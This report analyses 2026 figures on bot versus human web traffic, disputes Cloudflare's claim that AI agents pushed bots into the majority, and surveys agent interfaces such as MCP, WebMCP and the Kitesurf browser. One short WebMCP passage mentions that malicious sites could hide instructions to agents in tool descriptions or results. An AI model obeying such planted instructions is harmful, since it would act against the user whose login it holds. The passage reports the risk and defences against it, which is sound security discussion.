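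These percentages mostly reflect where companies keep their servers. A crawler in a Singapore data centre counts towards Singapore's total, regardless of who owns it or which sites it visits. According to PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026), the state of Hesse sends 46.1% of Germany's bot traffic, and the province of North Holland sends 55.9% of the Netherlands' bot traffic. Both have far more data centres than their populations would suggest. Cloudflare's yearly review traced a quarter of the world's bot traffic in 2025 to the cloud services of Amazon and Google, which rent computers to anyone.

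The 11.8% figure is the bot share of requests sent from Mexico. The crawlers that read a Mexican hotel's pages may be running in Virginia or Singapore, so the hotel can't conclude that only 11.8% of the requests it receives come from bots. The worldwide average is no better a guide to a single site. A small hotel with few human visitors to its site and regular visits from every search engine might get nearly all its page requests from bots.

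### What other companies count

Like Cloudflare, Imperva, a security company owned by Thales, has reported a bot majority, with bots making up 51% of traffic in 2024. TechnologyChecker cites that figure and says Imperva's 2026 report also put bots at more than half. Thales dates the crossover to 2023 and SiliconANGLE dates it to more than a decade ago, which is further evidence that June 2026 was not the first time bots were in the majority.

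Imperva's bot percentage is higher than Cloudflare's figure for all requests mainly because the two companies measure different traffic. Imperva's data comes from the applications it protects, and companies tend to buy protection for the places where bots cause trouble, such as login pages and checkouts. According to TechnologyChecker, Imperva also counts more doubtful requests as automated. HUMAN Security, a fraud-detection company, also reports a bot majority "by some measures". Akamai put bots at 42% of web traffic in 2024.

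| Company | Bot share | Whose traffic, and what counts | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, in TechnologyChecker | 35.5% | All requests to sites on Cloudflare's network | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Cloudflare, in The Stack | 60.5% | HTML requests to the same sites | August 2026 |
| Imperva, in TechnologyChecker | 51% | Traffic to applications the company protects, with a broad definition of bots | 2024 |
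| Thales, in TechnologyChecker | more than 50% | The same kind of traffic | 2026 report |
| HUMAN Security, in TechnologyChecker | more than half "by some measures" | Traffic of businesses that buy fraud and bot protection | 2026 |
| Akamai | 42% | Web traffic, as Akamai sees it | 2024 |

Akamai's 42%, Imperva's 51% and Cloudflare's 60.5% can't form a single trend, because the companies have different customers, define bots differently and count different kinds of request. Only a single company's series can show growth, and only while its method stays the same.

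TechnologyChecker treats bots' share of all requests on Cloudflare's network as the figure for the whole web, because it considers the network large and "neutral". The network is large, but site owners often choose Cloudflare because they have a problem with bots, so its customers may attract more bots than other sites do. They may also attract fewer, if bot operators learn to avoid sites that block their bots. There is no random sample of the world's websites to compare the network with. Every company in the table, including Cloudflare, also sells protection against bots.

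### Are pages the right thing to count?

The flyingpenguin post accuses Prince of lying and calls the announcement a sales pitch for Cloudflare's charging tools. The post is right that Prince chose the HTML figure over the lower one on the same dashboard and presented it as a fact about the internet. But showing that he lied requires evidence of what he knew and intended, and the post offers only a motive. The post also objects that AI agents make up a very small part of the bot traffic, which is a separate question from how many bots there are.

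Botcrawl's narrower objection is that Radar covers only requests that Cloudflare can see and has classified, so it doesn't cover every website, app and private server. Every company's count has the same limit. It would matter less if Prince had said "on our network", as he did in August.

The specialists on IBM's panel doubted that much had changed. Rynne Whitnah, who works on IBM's AI partnerships, said that search crawlers and scrapers had long outnumbered people and called the new figure "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one". Cloudflare's review of 2025 supports her view, since bots already made about the same share of HTML requests at the start of that year.

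Whitnah also suggested that Radar misses some human readers. Google's AMP system stores copies of certain web pages and shows them to people directly. Someone who reads a copy may never send a request to the publisher's site, so Cloudflare would have no request to count. The number of readers missed this way is unknown.

Her colleague Sandi Besen observed that one question to a research agent may set off some 20 searches. The bot share can therefore rise even while people use the web as much as before, or more. She also said that many sites with technical documentation now offer a plain text file so that language models needn't work through the HTML. She gave this as a reason to be wary of Cloudflare's number, but it probably makes the bot share look too low, because an agent that reads a text file instead of a web page makes one fewer HTML request.

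The best argument for counting HTML requests is that they are the closest measure of page visits. The bot share of all requests depends heavily on a site's design. If the first hotel adds 20 photographs to its home page, each new guest's browser makes 20 more requests. With the same people and bots visiting, the bot share of all requests falls, but the bot share of HTML requests stays the same.

Publishers care about pages for a similar reason. The travel magazine's advertising income depends on how many people open a review, and loading the review's 40 image files earns it nothing extra. VPNCentral concluded in June that publishers and advertisers could no longer assume that most of their traffic represents human attention. That is a fair conclusion for page requests on Cloudflare's network, but Cloudflare's own figures supported it equally well in 2025.

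Counting HTML requests has its own bias because it misses much of what people do online, mostly long sessions on one site or app. On websites that work like apps, such as maps and email, a person may load one page and use it for an hour while it fetches new data in the background. That hour counts as one HTML request, the same as a crawler's half-second visit. Phone apps often fetch no HTML at all.

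The company that pays for a site's servers is concerned with cost. Every request costs money to answer, whether it is for HTML or a photograph, and a bot that requests thousands of rarely visited pages can account for a larger share of the cost than of the requests. The site's own records are more useful for measuring this than either percentage.

Crawlers often don't get the pages they request. In the third quarter of 2026, 46.7% of requests from the crawlers that Radar tracks succeeded, down from 73.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker. Another 37.3% got 4xx errors, which include refusals and missing pages, and the rest got redirects or other replies.

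If all bots had the same success rate as these crawlers and every human request succeeded, people would have received most of the HTML pages delivered in August, even though bots made most of the requests. Of every 1,000 requests, 605 came from bots and 395 from people. The bots would have received 282 pages, or 42% of those delivered. Counting redirects and other replies as successes would raise their share to 49%.

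The assumptions probably overstate people's share of delivered pages. Crawlers that identify themselves are easy to block, but bots that pass for ordinary browsers are more likely to get the pages they request. People also run into errors. Better data could put the bots' share back above half.

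## How much of the automated traffic comes from AI agents?

AI agents probably make no more than a few percent of bots' requests, although some agents are very hard to count. Crawlers make far more. Prince nevertheless attributed the June crossover to "agentic traffic growing so fast". Cloudflare Radar's bot share includes agents, crawlers and search indexers, but Tom's Hardware reported that Cloudflare was charting agents as distinct from traditional bots.

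### What the bots are doing

A hotel's website might be visited in one day by several kinds of AI bot, as well as by search eng crawlers, monitoring services and bots that try to steal passwords. A training crawler copies the hotel's pages to help build a language model. An AI search crawler stores them in an index that a chatbot can later use to answer questions. A user-action fetch happens when someone asks a chatbot about hotels near the station and the chatbot opens the hotel's page before replying. Cloudflare (2025) gives a similar example, a search for holiday flights. An agent might also choose dates and fill in the booking form.

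User-action fetches and form-filling agents are easy to confuse because both act on a person's request, and both are agents in the broad sense. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, a public tracker of AI bots, reserves the term "AI agent" for software that completes complex tasks in an actual web browser. It calls a program that fetches pages for an answer an "AI assistant"; a program that only fetches pages can't do things like book a room.

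Radar has one chart that sorts verified bots by type and another, with a different base, that sorts AI bots' requests by the purpose each operator declares. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives both breakdowns for the third quarter. Neither separates out form-filling agents or malicious bots, so the last two rows below come from HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), which covers sites that pay the company for protection.

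| Kind of bot | Share | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine crawlers | 26.1% | Verified-bot requests | Third quarter of 2026 |
| AI crawlers | 22.1% | Verified-bot requests | Third quarter of 2026 |
| AI search bots | 7.0% | Verified-bot requests | Third quarter of 2026 |
| AI assistants | 3.4% | Verified-bot requests | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Training | 47.6% | AI-bot requests | Third quarter of 2026 |
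| Mixed purpose | 38.9% | AI-bot requests | Third quarter of 2026 |
| AI search | 8.3% | AI-bot requests | Third quarter of 2026 |
| User-action fetches | 3.7% | AI-bot requests | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Undeclared purpose | 1.6% | AI-bot requests | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Agents that click and fill in forms | 1.7% | AI-driven traffic to HUMAN's customers | December 2025 |
| Scraping attacks | 18.2% | All traffic to HUMAN's median customer | 2025 |

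The verified-bot rows add up to about 59%. The other 41% comes from monitoring services and all the remaining types of bot that Cloudflare verifies.

Bots of all kinds made 35.5% of requests in the third quarter. If Cloudflare had verified all of them, these percentages would mean that AI assistants made about 1.2% of all requests, and all the AI categories together about 11.5%. Many bots are unverified, so the real shares for AI bots that identify themselves must be lower.

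Radar's entry for Claude-User, Anthropic's user-fetch bot, doesn't fit its total for AI assistants. According to TechnologyChecker, the bot made 10.8% of verified-bot requests in June and 5.7% in September, when Radar listed it as Claude. Yet AI assistants as a group made only 3.4% over the quarter. Cloudflare may put the bot in another category, or the entry may include some of Anthropic's bulk crawling. If all the entry's requests were user fetches, the assistants' share would be nearer 9% of verified-bot requests.

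The chart of AI bots includes a lot of ordinary search crawling. Its "mixed purpose" category is mostly Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, which collect pages for search and for AI in the same visit. Googlebot alone made 23.8% of the requests in the chart. Without the mixed group, the user-action share rises to only 6%.

Cloudflare has also reclassified requests in this chart twice since July, including those from past months. It first moved some from training to mixed purpose, then others from search to training. As a result, when TechnologyChecker downloaded the data again, the search share for August was 8.4%, down from the 16.5% it had published. Neither change affected the user-action share, so it is the most dependable figure in the chart for tracking agents.

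According to Radar data in Elbeyoglu's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026), user-action fetches made up 3.9% of AI-bot requests in October and search crawling 11.6%. One very large source may have distorted those figures. From the week of 21 September, the figures for six countries, including Germany and Japan, became almost identical, which Elbeyoglu attributes to a single source outweighing all other traffic there. Bots' share of all requests jumped that same week. Relabelling could explain the jump, but so could a new source of that size.

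The mix varies widely between countries. User-action fetches made up 55.2% of AI-bot requests to Australian sites in October and 64.0% of those to Swiss sites. A hotel in Zurich could therefore get more visits from AI acting for people planning trips than from training crawlers. But a few large sites can dominate a small country's figures, so the hotel would need to check its own records.

Malicious bots are probably a much larger group than agents, at least on the sites HUMAN protects. Attempted scraping attacks rose from a median of 10.0% of traffic in 2022 to 18.2% in 2025. Across all the traffic HUMAN analysed, the shares of benign and malicious automation differed by only half a percentage point. But HUMAN decides which scraping counts as an attack, and the balance could be quite different on an ordinary hotel's site.

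### Did agents push bots past people?

AI bots other than Googlebot made 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025. Their share ranged from 2.4% in early April to 6.4% in late June, according to Search Engine Journal. If we exclude them from the averages that PPC Land published, other bots still made a majority of the remaining requests, about 55%.

Prince's claim was about growth, so the months before June 2026 are a fairer test. On 2 December 2025, people made 47 of every 100 HTML requests and bots made 53, including nine from Googlebot and AI bots. If people's requests then stayed level, bots had to add nearly 11 requests to the original 100 to reach 57.5% of the new total.

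User-action fetches can't have supplied them. These fetches made up about 2.2% of AI-bot requests in January, or roughly 0.2 of the nine. To add 11 by June, they would have had to grow more than 50-fold and make up over half of all AI-bot requests, but their share in June was 2.6%. This calculation is rough, because Radar's purpose chart covers all types of content and only about three-quarters of AI bots' requests are for HTML, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap.

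The claim is possible if "agentic traffic" includes every AI bot plus Googlebot. The nine requests would then have had to slightly more than double in six months, to about 20. But that definition of "agentic" is too broad, because over 90% of AI-bot requests in June were for training or mixed purposes, and those crawlers visit pages whether or not anyone has asked a question.

Agents that don't identify themselves could also have contributed. Cloudflare might recognise their requests as automated without knowing that they came from an AI model, and so have counted them among the "non-AI" bots in its yearly review. Prince may have internal data on such agents, but in the Earnings Whispers transcript he said only that requests from agents continue "to grow unabated" and gave no number. The public figures support only the smaller claim that AI crawling of all kinds helped to raise the bot share.

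### Why small categories grow so fast

HUMAN reports that traffic from AI agents was 7,851% higher in 2025 than in 2024, or about 80 times as much. It also says that 2024 started from "a very low base". The category includes browsers with a built-in agent, such as ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and general-purpose agents such as ChatGPT Agent. Almost none of these products existed at the start of 2024.

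By December 2025, agents generated 1.7% of what HUMAN calls AI-driven traffic, meaning traffic generated by or for AI systems. That category excludes people and ordinary bots, so agents' share of all the traffic HUMAN observed was smaller. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes HUMAN's chief executive as saying that about 2% of the online traffic it observed was agentic. Agents can't make up 2% of all traffic if they make up only 1.7% of one part of it, so he was probably rounding the 1.7% and not mentioning that it covered only AI-driven traffic.

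The growth of each category is easier to compare in amounts than in percentages. If AI-driven traffic in January 2025 is set at 100, HUMAN's figures put it at about 287 in December:

| Category | January 2025 | December 2025 | Added | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 90 | 212 | 122 | 136% |
| AI scrapers | 10 | 69 | 59 | 597% |
| Agents | close to 0 | 5 | 5 | 7,851%, from 2024 to 2025 |

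"AI scrapers" here are bots that fetch current information, such as prices and news, for AI products to use in their answers. Agents grew fastest by far but accounted for less than 3% of the increase, while about two-thirds came from training crawlers, which grew by the smallest percentage. Osmonbekov compared the agents' 7,851% growth with the scrapers' 597% as if both covered the same period, but HUMAN measured the scrapers from January to December 2025 and the agents from one year to the next.

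HUMAN found that 77% of traffic from AI agents went to product and search pages, 8.8% to account pages and 2.3% to checkouts. The checkout visits don't show whether the agents completed the purchases themselves. An agent could, for example, fill in a hotel guest's details on the payment page and leave her to press the button. HUMAN nonetheless treats the visits as proof that agents now complete purchases without a person.

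Cloudflare told Japanese reporters at a press briefing on 27 August that AI agent traffic had risen by about 1,700% in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか* (2026). That is about an 18-fold increase, less than a quarter of HUMAN's 80-fold. The two companies see different sites and measured different years, and agent traffic was already larger by 2025, so slower growth would be expected.

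The 1,700% increase is much harder to reconcile with Radar's count of user-action fetches. The share of AI-bot requests made up of these fetches only doubled, from 1.8% in the third quarter of 2025 to 3.7% a year later. Googlebot's share fell from 41.9% to 23.8%. If Googlebot made as many requests as before, total AI-bot requests grew about 1.8-fold and user-action fetches about 3.5-fold. For user-action fetches to have grown 18-fold, Googlebot would have had to crawl five times as much as a year earlier. Cloudflare is presumably counting a narrower group of agents whose traffic started from almost nothing.

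User-action fetches rose more than 15-fold in 2025, according to Search Engine Land. In January 2026 they still made up only about 2.2% of AI-bot requests.

### Agents that page counts miss

These figures leave out some agents, because Cloudflare may count an assistant in the user's own browser as human. HUMAN found that browsers with built-in agents, the kind easiest to mistake for a person, grew faster in 2025 than separate agents did. In HUMAN's full-year data, Comet accounted for 0.4% of AI-driven traffic and ChatGPT Agent for 0.2%, but these figures cover only the agents HUMAN recognised.

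Other traffic can also be miscounted as AI bots. HUMAN found that a significant portion of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from servers that didn't belong to those companies. Attackers use these names because some sites let well-known AI bots through. Radar's data identifies AI bots by the name in the user-agent string, so it may include impostors, as Elbeyoglu points out.

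Agents don't always get the pages they request. Outside the six unusual countries, 24.4% of user-action requests in October succeeded, compared with 62.7% of training requests. Sites refused about a third of the user-action requests, and nearly a fifth were for pages that didn't exist. User-action requests therefore make up an even smaller share of the pages AI bots read than of the requests they send.

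Other agents skip web pages. If the hotel offers an API, an agent can request Friday's price through it without loading any HTML. In October, 73% of AI bots' requests were for HTML, 8.4% were for plain text and 5.4% were for JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The plain-text share had nearly doubled since February. The count behind Prince's announcement included only HTML requests, so it left out the others.

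Two companies that sell services through APIs report far higher shares for agents than any website count does. One is Stripe, a payments company. Osmonbekov's article, which draws on a July report from the research firm PitchBook, says that agents issue 70% of the commands used to fetch data through Stripe's API. The article describes command-line tools, which developers operate by typing instructions, in almost the same words, so the 70% probably covers commands in Stripe's command-line tool, which coding agents can easily use. It doesn't mean that agents make 70% of the payments Stripe handles, or even 70% of all requests to its API.

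The article's other example is Alpaca, a brokerage that lets customers trade through an API. According to the article, Alpaca's monthly API calls "grew from single digits" in the last quarter of 2025 to 30% in the first quarter of 2026, driven by agents. This probably means that agents' share of calls rose to 30%, though it could also be a growth rate. Customers of both companies are unusually likely to write software, so neither percentage is a good guide to agent traffic at a hotel or a magazine. But they do show that agents could become very common in some kinds of business while barely affecting counts of web page requests.

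### Could bots outnumber people a thousand to one?

In August, Prince forecast that non-human traffic would be a thousand times human traffic within five years, largely because of the growth of agents. TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'* repeated TechSpot's mistake of attributing the forecast to Seifert, the chief financial officer.

When Prince makes the forecast in the StatementDog transcript, he compares "non-human traffic" with "human traffic" but doesn't say whether he means HTML requests, all requests or the amount of data. He probably meant HTML requests, because he had just said that bots were already ahead, which was true only of those. The forecast also covers every kind of bot, so a thousandfold ratio would include the search crawlers and password-stealing bots that visit the hotel's site as well as the booking agents.

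When all requests are counted, bots are further from making 1,000 requests for each human one. They made 0.55 in the third quarter, so reaching 1,000 would take an 1,800-fold increase, or growth of about 4.5-fold every year for five years. The ratio grew only 1.28-fold over the past year. At 1,000 to one, bots would have to make a million requests a day, or nearly 12 every second, for each person whose browser makes 1,000 a day.

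The overall growth rate may be a poor guide, however, because it could conceal a small group of bots that is growing much faster than the rest. Suppose agents now make one request for every 100 human ones and grow 18-fold each year, as Cloudflare's 1,700% would imply, while people and other bots stay level:

| Years from now | Agent requests per human request | Other bot requests per human request | Bot share of all requests |
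|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 42% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.55 | 79% |
| 3 | 58 | 0.55 | 98% |
| 4 | 1,050 | 0.55 | 99.9% |

On these assumptions, bots would reach a thousand requests per human request a year earlier than Prince predicted, and the first year would look unremarkable. The starting point is a guess, but the growth rate affects the result far more. If agent traffic instead grew 3.5-fold a year, roughly the rate for user-action fetches, agents would make only about five requests per human request after five years.

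One question can set off many page visits, such as the 5,000 in Prince's camera example or the 20 or so searches Besen described on IBM's panel. This is the usual argument for growth of 18-fold a year, but it explains only a one-time rise in traffic, and growth at that rate needs a continuing cause. If agents made 20 requests for every one that people make now, the ratio would level off at about 20. For it to rise further, people would have to give agents far more to do, each task would have to involve more and more pages, or agents would have to work constantly without being asked.

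AI companies can also answer questions without fetching a page each time. A search crawler can store the hotel's page once, and a chatbot can use that copy to answer thousands of people. The copy would be too old for tonight's room prices, but it would work for the hotel's address or whether it takes dogs. AI search crawling rose from 1.3% to 8.3% of AI-bot requests in the year to the third quarter, a much steeper rise than for user-action fetches.

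Cost would also slow the growth, and Prince's plan to charge agents for each request would raise that cost. At a tenth of a cent per request, visiting 5,000 shops would cost $5, which is a lot to pay for advice on a cheap camera. An agent that had to pay would probably check only 20 shops.

The best evidence for the forecast would be a rapid rise in user-action fetches as a share of all requests, together with records from AI companies showing more page visits per question. So far, neither Radar's nor HUMAN's data shows uninterrupted growth. In Radar's data, user-action fetches made up 4.8% of AI-bot requests in August, fell to 3.1% in September and rose to 3.9% in October. In HUMAN's, AI-driven traffic peaked in October 2025 at 3.6 times its January level and then fell.

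If agent traffic is growing 18-fold a year from the level in the table, bots should make about four-fifths of all requests by the autumn of 2028. According to Elbeyoglu, bots made 39.3% of requests in October 2026, already more than halfway from the table's starting point to its figure for the first year. But nearly all of the increase since the summer came from the unexplained jump on 24 September.

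## What is being built so that agents can read and use websites?

AI agents can already use ordinary websites, but slowly and at some expense. Suppose the guest asks her agent to book a table for two in the hotel's restaurant at 7:30 on Friday evening. The agent opens the restaurant's page and receives everything a browser needs to display it, including layout code and scripts. It then has to work out which button books a table rather than a room.

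AI models read text as tokens, fragments usually a little shorter than a word, and AI companies charge by the token. *webMCP* (Perera, 2025) estimates that agents process 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of HTML for an action as simple as adding an item to a shopping cart. Booking a restaurant table might take nine steps: open the site, close the cookie notice, find the booking page, open the calendar, pick Friday, set the party size, pick a time, type in the guest's details and press the button. If the agent rereads a 10,000-token page after each step, it processes 90,000 tokens to make one reservation.

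Any of these steps can go wrong. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* says a renamed button, an unexpected pop-up or an unusual date picker can each disrupt an agent's work. Cloudflare's *Changelog* says the company's remote browser service, Browser Run, lets a stuck agent pause and hand over to a person, for example at a login page. The booking may then go through, but the guest has to do part of the work herself.

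### Pages without the layout

One remedy is to send the agent less code. Markdown is a way of formatting text with a few plain symbols, such as a dash for each item in a list. In HTML, the restaurant's opening hours might look like this:

```html
<li class="hours-row"><span class="label">Dinner</span>
<span class="value">18:00–22:00</span></li>
```

In Markdown, the same line is `- Dinner 18:00–22:00`. With Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents, an agent adds a line to its request asking for Markdown, and the server sends a converted page instead of the HTML. People who open the same address still get the ordinary page. Cloudflare says the conversion saves tokens and bandwidth, but its August post about the service gave no figures.

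The conversion can also happen on the agent's side, without any change to the hotel's site. Browser Run can open an ordinary page and return it as Markdown or as an accessibility tree, a structured list of headings, links and buttons that browsers already prepare for screen readers. The tree would include a button named "Book a table" but not the code that positions and colours it.

An agent can find a restaurant's opening hours on a Markdown page, but it still needs to submit a form to book a table.

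Agents also have to find the right page. Some site owners publish a file called llms.txt, which lists the site's main pages and their addresses. The hotel's file might list the menu, room rates and cancellation terms. The Markdown version of *Kitesurf*, a Cloudflare documentation page, opens with the address of such a file and advice to fetch it before exploring further.

Publishing the file helps only if agents fetch it, and it isn't clear from Radar's public figures whether they do. AI bots' requests for plain text have risen this year, but the rise could include requests for either llms.txt or robots.txt, the file of crawling instructions that well-behaved bots check routinely. The hotel could learn more by searching its own server records for requests for llms.txt and checking which bots sent them.

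### Searching without opening pages

An agent doesn't have to open a web page if a search service has already indexed it and can return the relevant text. This can be faster than opening pages from a list of links, which is what a person usually gets from a search. Cloudflare AI Search lets owners of public sites make them searchable by agents, and Microsoft introduced Web IQ, a search service for agents, in June 2026.

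*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents on online shops using a search engine of this kind. The engine collected the shops' pages, removed the markup and navigation menus, and converted the remaining text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. When an agent sent a query, the engine returned the text whose embeddings were closest to the query's. A search for "somewhere quiet for dinner" could therefore find a "peaceful dining room", even though the phrases share no words.

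A stored copy also saves repeat visits. Cloudflare says well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed since they last fetched them. But a stored copy can't show which tables a restaurant has free on Friday, so the agent has to ask the restaurant.

NLWeb, an interface from Microsoft, lets an agent query a website in ordinary language. The site runs its own search and returns the results as structured data with standard labels. Every restaurant that used NLWeb would label its opening hours the same way, so an agent comparing ten of them wouldn't have to interpret ten formats.

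### Tools on the restaurant's server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a server offer tools to an AI agent. A tool is a named function that the agent can ask the server to run, such as `book_table`. When the agent requests a list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, such as a date, time and party size. The agent sends back the tool's name with those inputs filled in, and the server returns the result, such as a confirmation number.

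But someone has to build and maintain the server. Perera puts the cost at $10,000 to more than $100,000, but gives no source and is arguing for a cheaper alternative. A restaurant that already takes bookings through an API would probably pay much less. Each site also chooses its own tool names and inputs, so the agent has to read a new set of descriptions for each restaurant.

MCP gives models a standard way to connect to tools, but some tools, such as those that control a web browser, still require the model to work out where to click. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) tested models with Playwright MCP, a server that provides browser-control tools. The models struggled with browsing tasks, partly because the content of web pages was so varied and unpredictable.

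### The same booking through WebMCP

WebMCP puts the tools in the web page. When the guest's agent opens the restaurant's page, the page registers its tools with the browser, and the agent gets the list from there. A developer can turn an existing form into a tool by adding a few attributes to it, as InfoQ (2026) showed with a flight search. For the restaurant, the form's first lines might become:

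```html
<form toolname="book_table"
      tooldescription="Books a table in the hotel restaurant">
```

*Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes a second method for Chrome, for actions that don't involve a form. The developer writes a short script that registers a tool's name, description and inputs.

The agent can now skip the cookie notice and the calendar. It calls the tool with the details of the booking:

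```json
{"date": "2026-12-11", "time": "19:30", "people": 2}
```

The page runs its own booking code and returns a result, such as a confirmation or a message that the only free table is at 8:15. Cloudflare says the aim is to book a table in "one exchange instead of nine". The true number would be slightly higher, since the agent must first load the page and get the list of tools, and it needs a second call if 7:30 is full. Cloudflare (2026) noted in April that some tools also wait for the user to confirm a sensitive action.

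An MCP server can take a booking at any time, but WebMCP tools are available only while the page is open. They can use the guest's existing login, though, and she can watch the page change as the agent works. *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome team's plan for a public trial, presents this shared view as a feature of the design.

Using her login also carries a risk, because a malicious site could hide instructions to the agent in a tool's description or in the results the tool returns. Chrome's security guidance warns developers about both. OpenAI treats all such text as untrusted and runs a safety review on every tool call, according to Search Engine Journal, but these checks only reduce the risk.

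In August, Cloudflare began offering a way to add WebMCP to a site without changing the site's code. Rowe explains in *Give any website a WebMCP interface* that Cloudflare inserts one line into each page as it passes through the network, and this line loads a script that registers the tools. The preview is more limited than the title suggests. It has two packs of tools, one that reads the origin records attached to some image files and one that passes on tools from an MCP server the site already runs. A restaurant without an MCP server would therefore get the image tools but no way for agents to book a table through WebMCP.

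### How far WebMCP has spread

WebMCP is still an experiment. According to Google (2026), the company showed an early version in February and opened a trial in Chrome on 9 June that lets site owners use the feature on live sites for a limited time. In mid-October, Chrome's documentation still listed it as a trial. Microsoft has run a similar trial in Edge, and Microsoft's *WebMCP* lists the trial's expiry date as 17 November.

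As of late August, neither Firefox nor Safari supported it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was neutral. WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, opposed the proposal and listed privacy, security and duplication of existing features among its concerns. The specification comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and is not on track to become an official W3C standard. Another W3C group, the AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, has warned that companies may soon build so much on the current design that nobody can change it.

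For months there were tools but hardly any agents to use them. In April, Camden (2026) reported in *First testing of WebMCP* that he had registered a tool on his blog and asked Gemini in Chrome a question the tool could answer. Gemini never tried to run it, though Camden suspected he was testing it the wrong way.

In August, Shopify added ten WebMCP tools to every store built with Liquid, its template language, and OpenAI enabled ChatGPT's desktop browser to use such tools. ChatGPT can now search a Shopify store's catalogue and fill a cart. Shopify's checkout tool takes the shopper to the payment page but doesn't complete the purchase.

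Shopify added WebMCP to all these stores at once, whether or not their owners had heard of it, so the number of sites with WebMCP tools would be a poor measure of how many owners want them. Shopify doesn't document whether a merchant can switch off a tool or rewrite its description.

Usage would be a better measure, but by late August neither Shopify nor OpenAI had published the number of tool calls, completed tasks or purchases. Cloudflare Radar detects WebMCP on the sites it scans, which shows only that the tools exist. Chrome's team planned to collect usage and speed data during its trial.

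### How Kitesurf works

An agent that visits a site with none of these interfaces still needs a browser. Most automated browsing uses Chromium, and Cloudflare argues that giving every agent its own copy costs too much because Chromium needs so much memory and processing power. Kitesurf leaves out exact visual rendering, tabs, themes, extensions and synchronisation between devices.

Kitesurf runs on Workers, Cloudflare's service for running small programs across its network. Each part of the browser runs in an isolate, an isolated environment with its own memory that can start and stop quickly. Chromium normally needs a container, a larger package that holds the whole browser and the software it depends on.

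If the guest's agent used Kitesurf to open the restaurant's page, it would first connect to the Engine, the only component that accepts outside connections. The agent would connect using the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a set of commands that automation software already uses to control Chrome. Kitesurf supports only part of this protocol, but Cloudflare says that is enough for most agents. The Engine keeps a record of the session and fetches the page's HTML and scripts.

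PageScript then builds the DOM, the tree of elements that a page's scripts can read and change. It also applies the style rules and runs the scripts. Every new page gets a fresh isolate, so nothing from the last site remains in memory. Some scripts generate more code as they run, which Workers don't allow for security reasons. Kitesurf passes that code to a second JavaScript engine, Boa. *You can now self-host Kitesurf, Cloudflare's open-source browser for AI agents* (Zorz, 2026) describes Boa as a last resort.

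PageRenderer turns the result into an image or a PDF when the Engine needs one. It keeps no record of the page, so if it gets stuck, the Engine can shut it down and start another without losing the session.

Agents open whatever sites a task requires, so Kitesurf treats every page as hostile. A single component handles all internet traffic, keeps each page's cookies separate and blocks requests that break its rules. Each session also starts empty, which protects the guest from malicious sites but means that Kitesurf won't save her login for the restaurant's site.

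When part of a page fails, Kitesurf leaves a blank frame or omits the element and carries on. Cloudflare chose this so that one bad script couldn't end a session. But an agent might conclude that a restaurant doesn't take online bookings when the form has failed to load.

### Less memory, more time

Cloudflare compared Kitesurf with Chromium on 14 web addresses and published the medians of five runs:

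| Task and measure | Kitesurf | Chromium | Kitesurf compared with Chromium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot, processor time | 380 ms | 1,173 ms | 3.1 times less |
| HTML extraction, processor time | 229 ms | 877 ms | 3.8 times less |
| Screenshot, memory | 57.8 MiB | 271.0 MiB | 4.7 times less |
| HTML extraction, memory | 39.4 MiB | 273.7 MiB | 7.0 times less |
| Screenshot, total time | 1,148 ms | 637 ms | 1.8 times slower |
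| HTML extraction, total time | 820 ms | 472 ms | 1.7 times slower |

The memory saving is smaller than it looks, because Kitesurf holds its memory for longer. Multiplying memory by total time gives Kitesurf an advantage of 2.6 times for screenshots and 4.0 times for HTML extraction. That is roughly how many times more jobs the same memory could handle in an hour. However, Chromium's times were helped by its copies already running when the test began.

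Cloudflare chose the addresses and ran the test itself. Taking a screenshot and extracting HTML are also much simpler than booking a table, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an agent using Kitesurf would succeed.

Cloudflare says that memory and processor time "actually drive your bill". But *Cloudflare Kitesurf*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, points out that Cloudflare's published prices for remote browsing are based on how long the browser runs. At those prices, a customer would pay more for Kitesurf, while Cloudflare would keep the savings on memory. Kitesurf is free while in beta, though, and Cloudflare could set a different price later.

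Kitesurf also can't display WebGL, the 3D graphics that some sites use, or pass the checks that some sites run to confirm that a visitor has a real browser. Cloudflare's documentation page, *Kitesurf*, recommends Chromium for those jobs. It also reports that Kitesurf passes more than 235,000 of the Web Platform Tests, a shared set of tests of whether browsers follow web standards, up from about 215,000 at launch. Coverage is 97% for the DOM and 96% for HTML but 83% for web addresses. Cloudflare acknowledged in August that a browser can follow the standards and still have trouble with real sites.

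Cloudflare sells bot checks that might block its own browser, Kitesurf. InfoQ reported in August that a user on the forum Hacker News had asked whether Cloudflare's network would let the browser through or block it like any other scraper. Agent builders on Reddit were still asking in December, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Open-Sources its Kitesurf Browser Engine for AI Agents* (2026). If Kitesurf gets the lowest possible bot score, as Cloudflare's remote browser service did in 2025, a hotel that uses Cloudflare to block all bots would block Kitesurf too.

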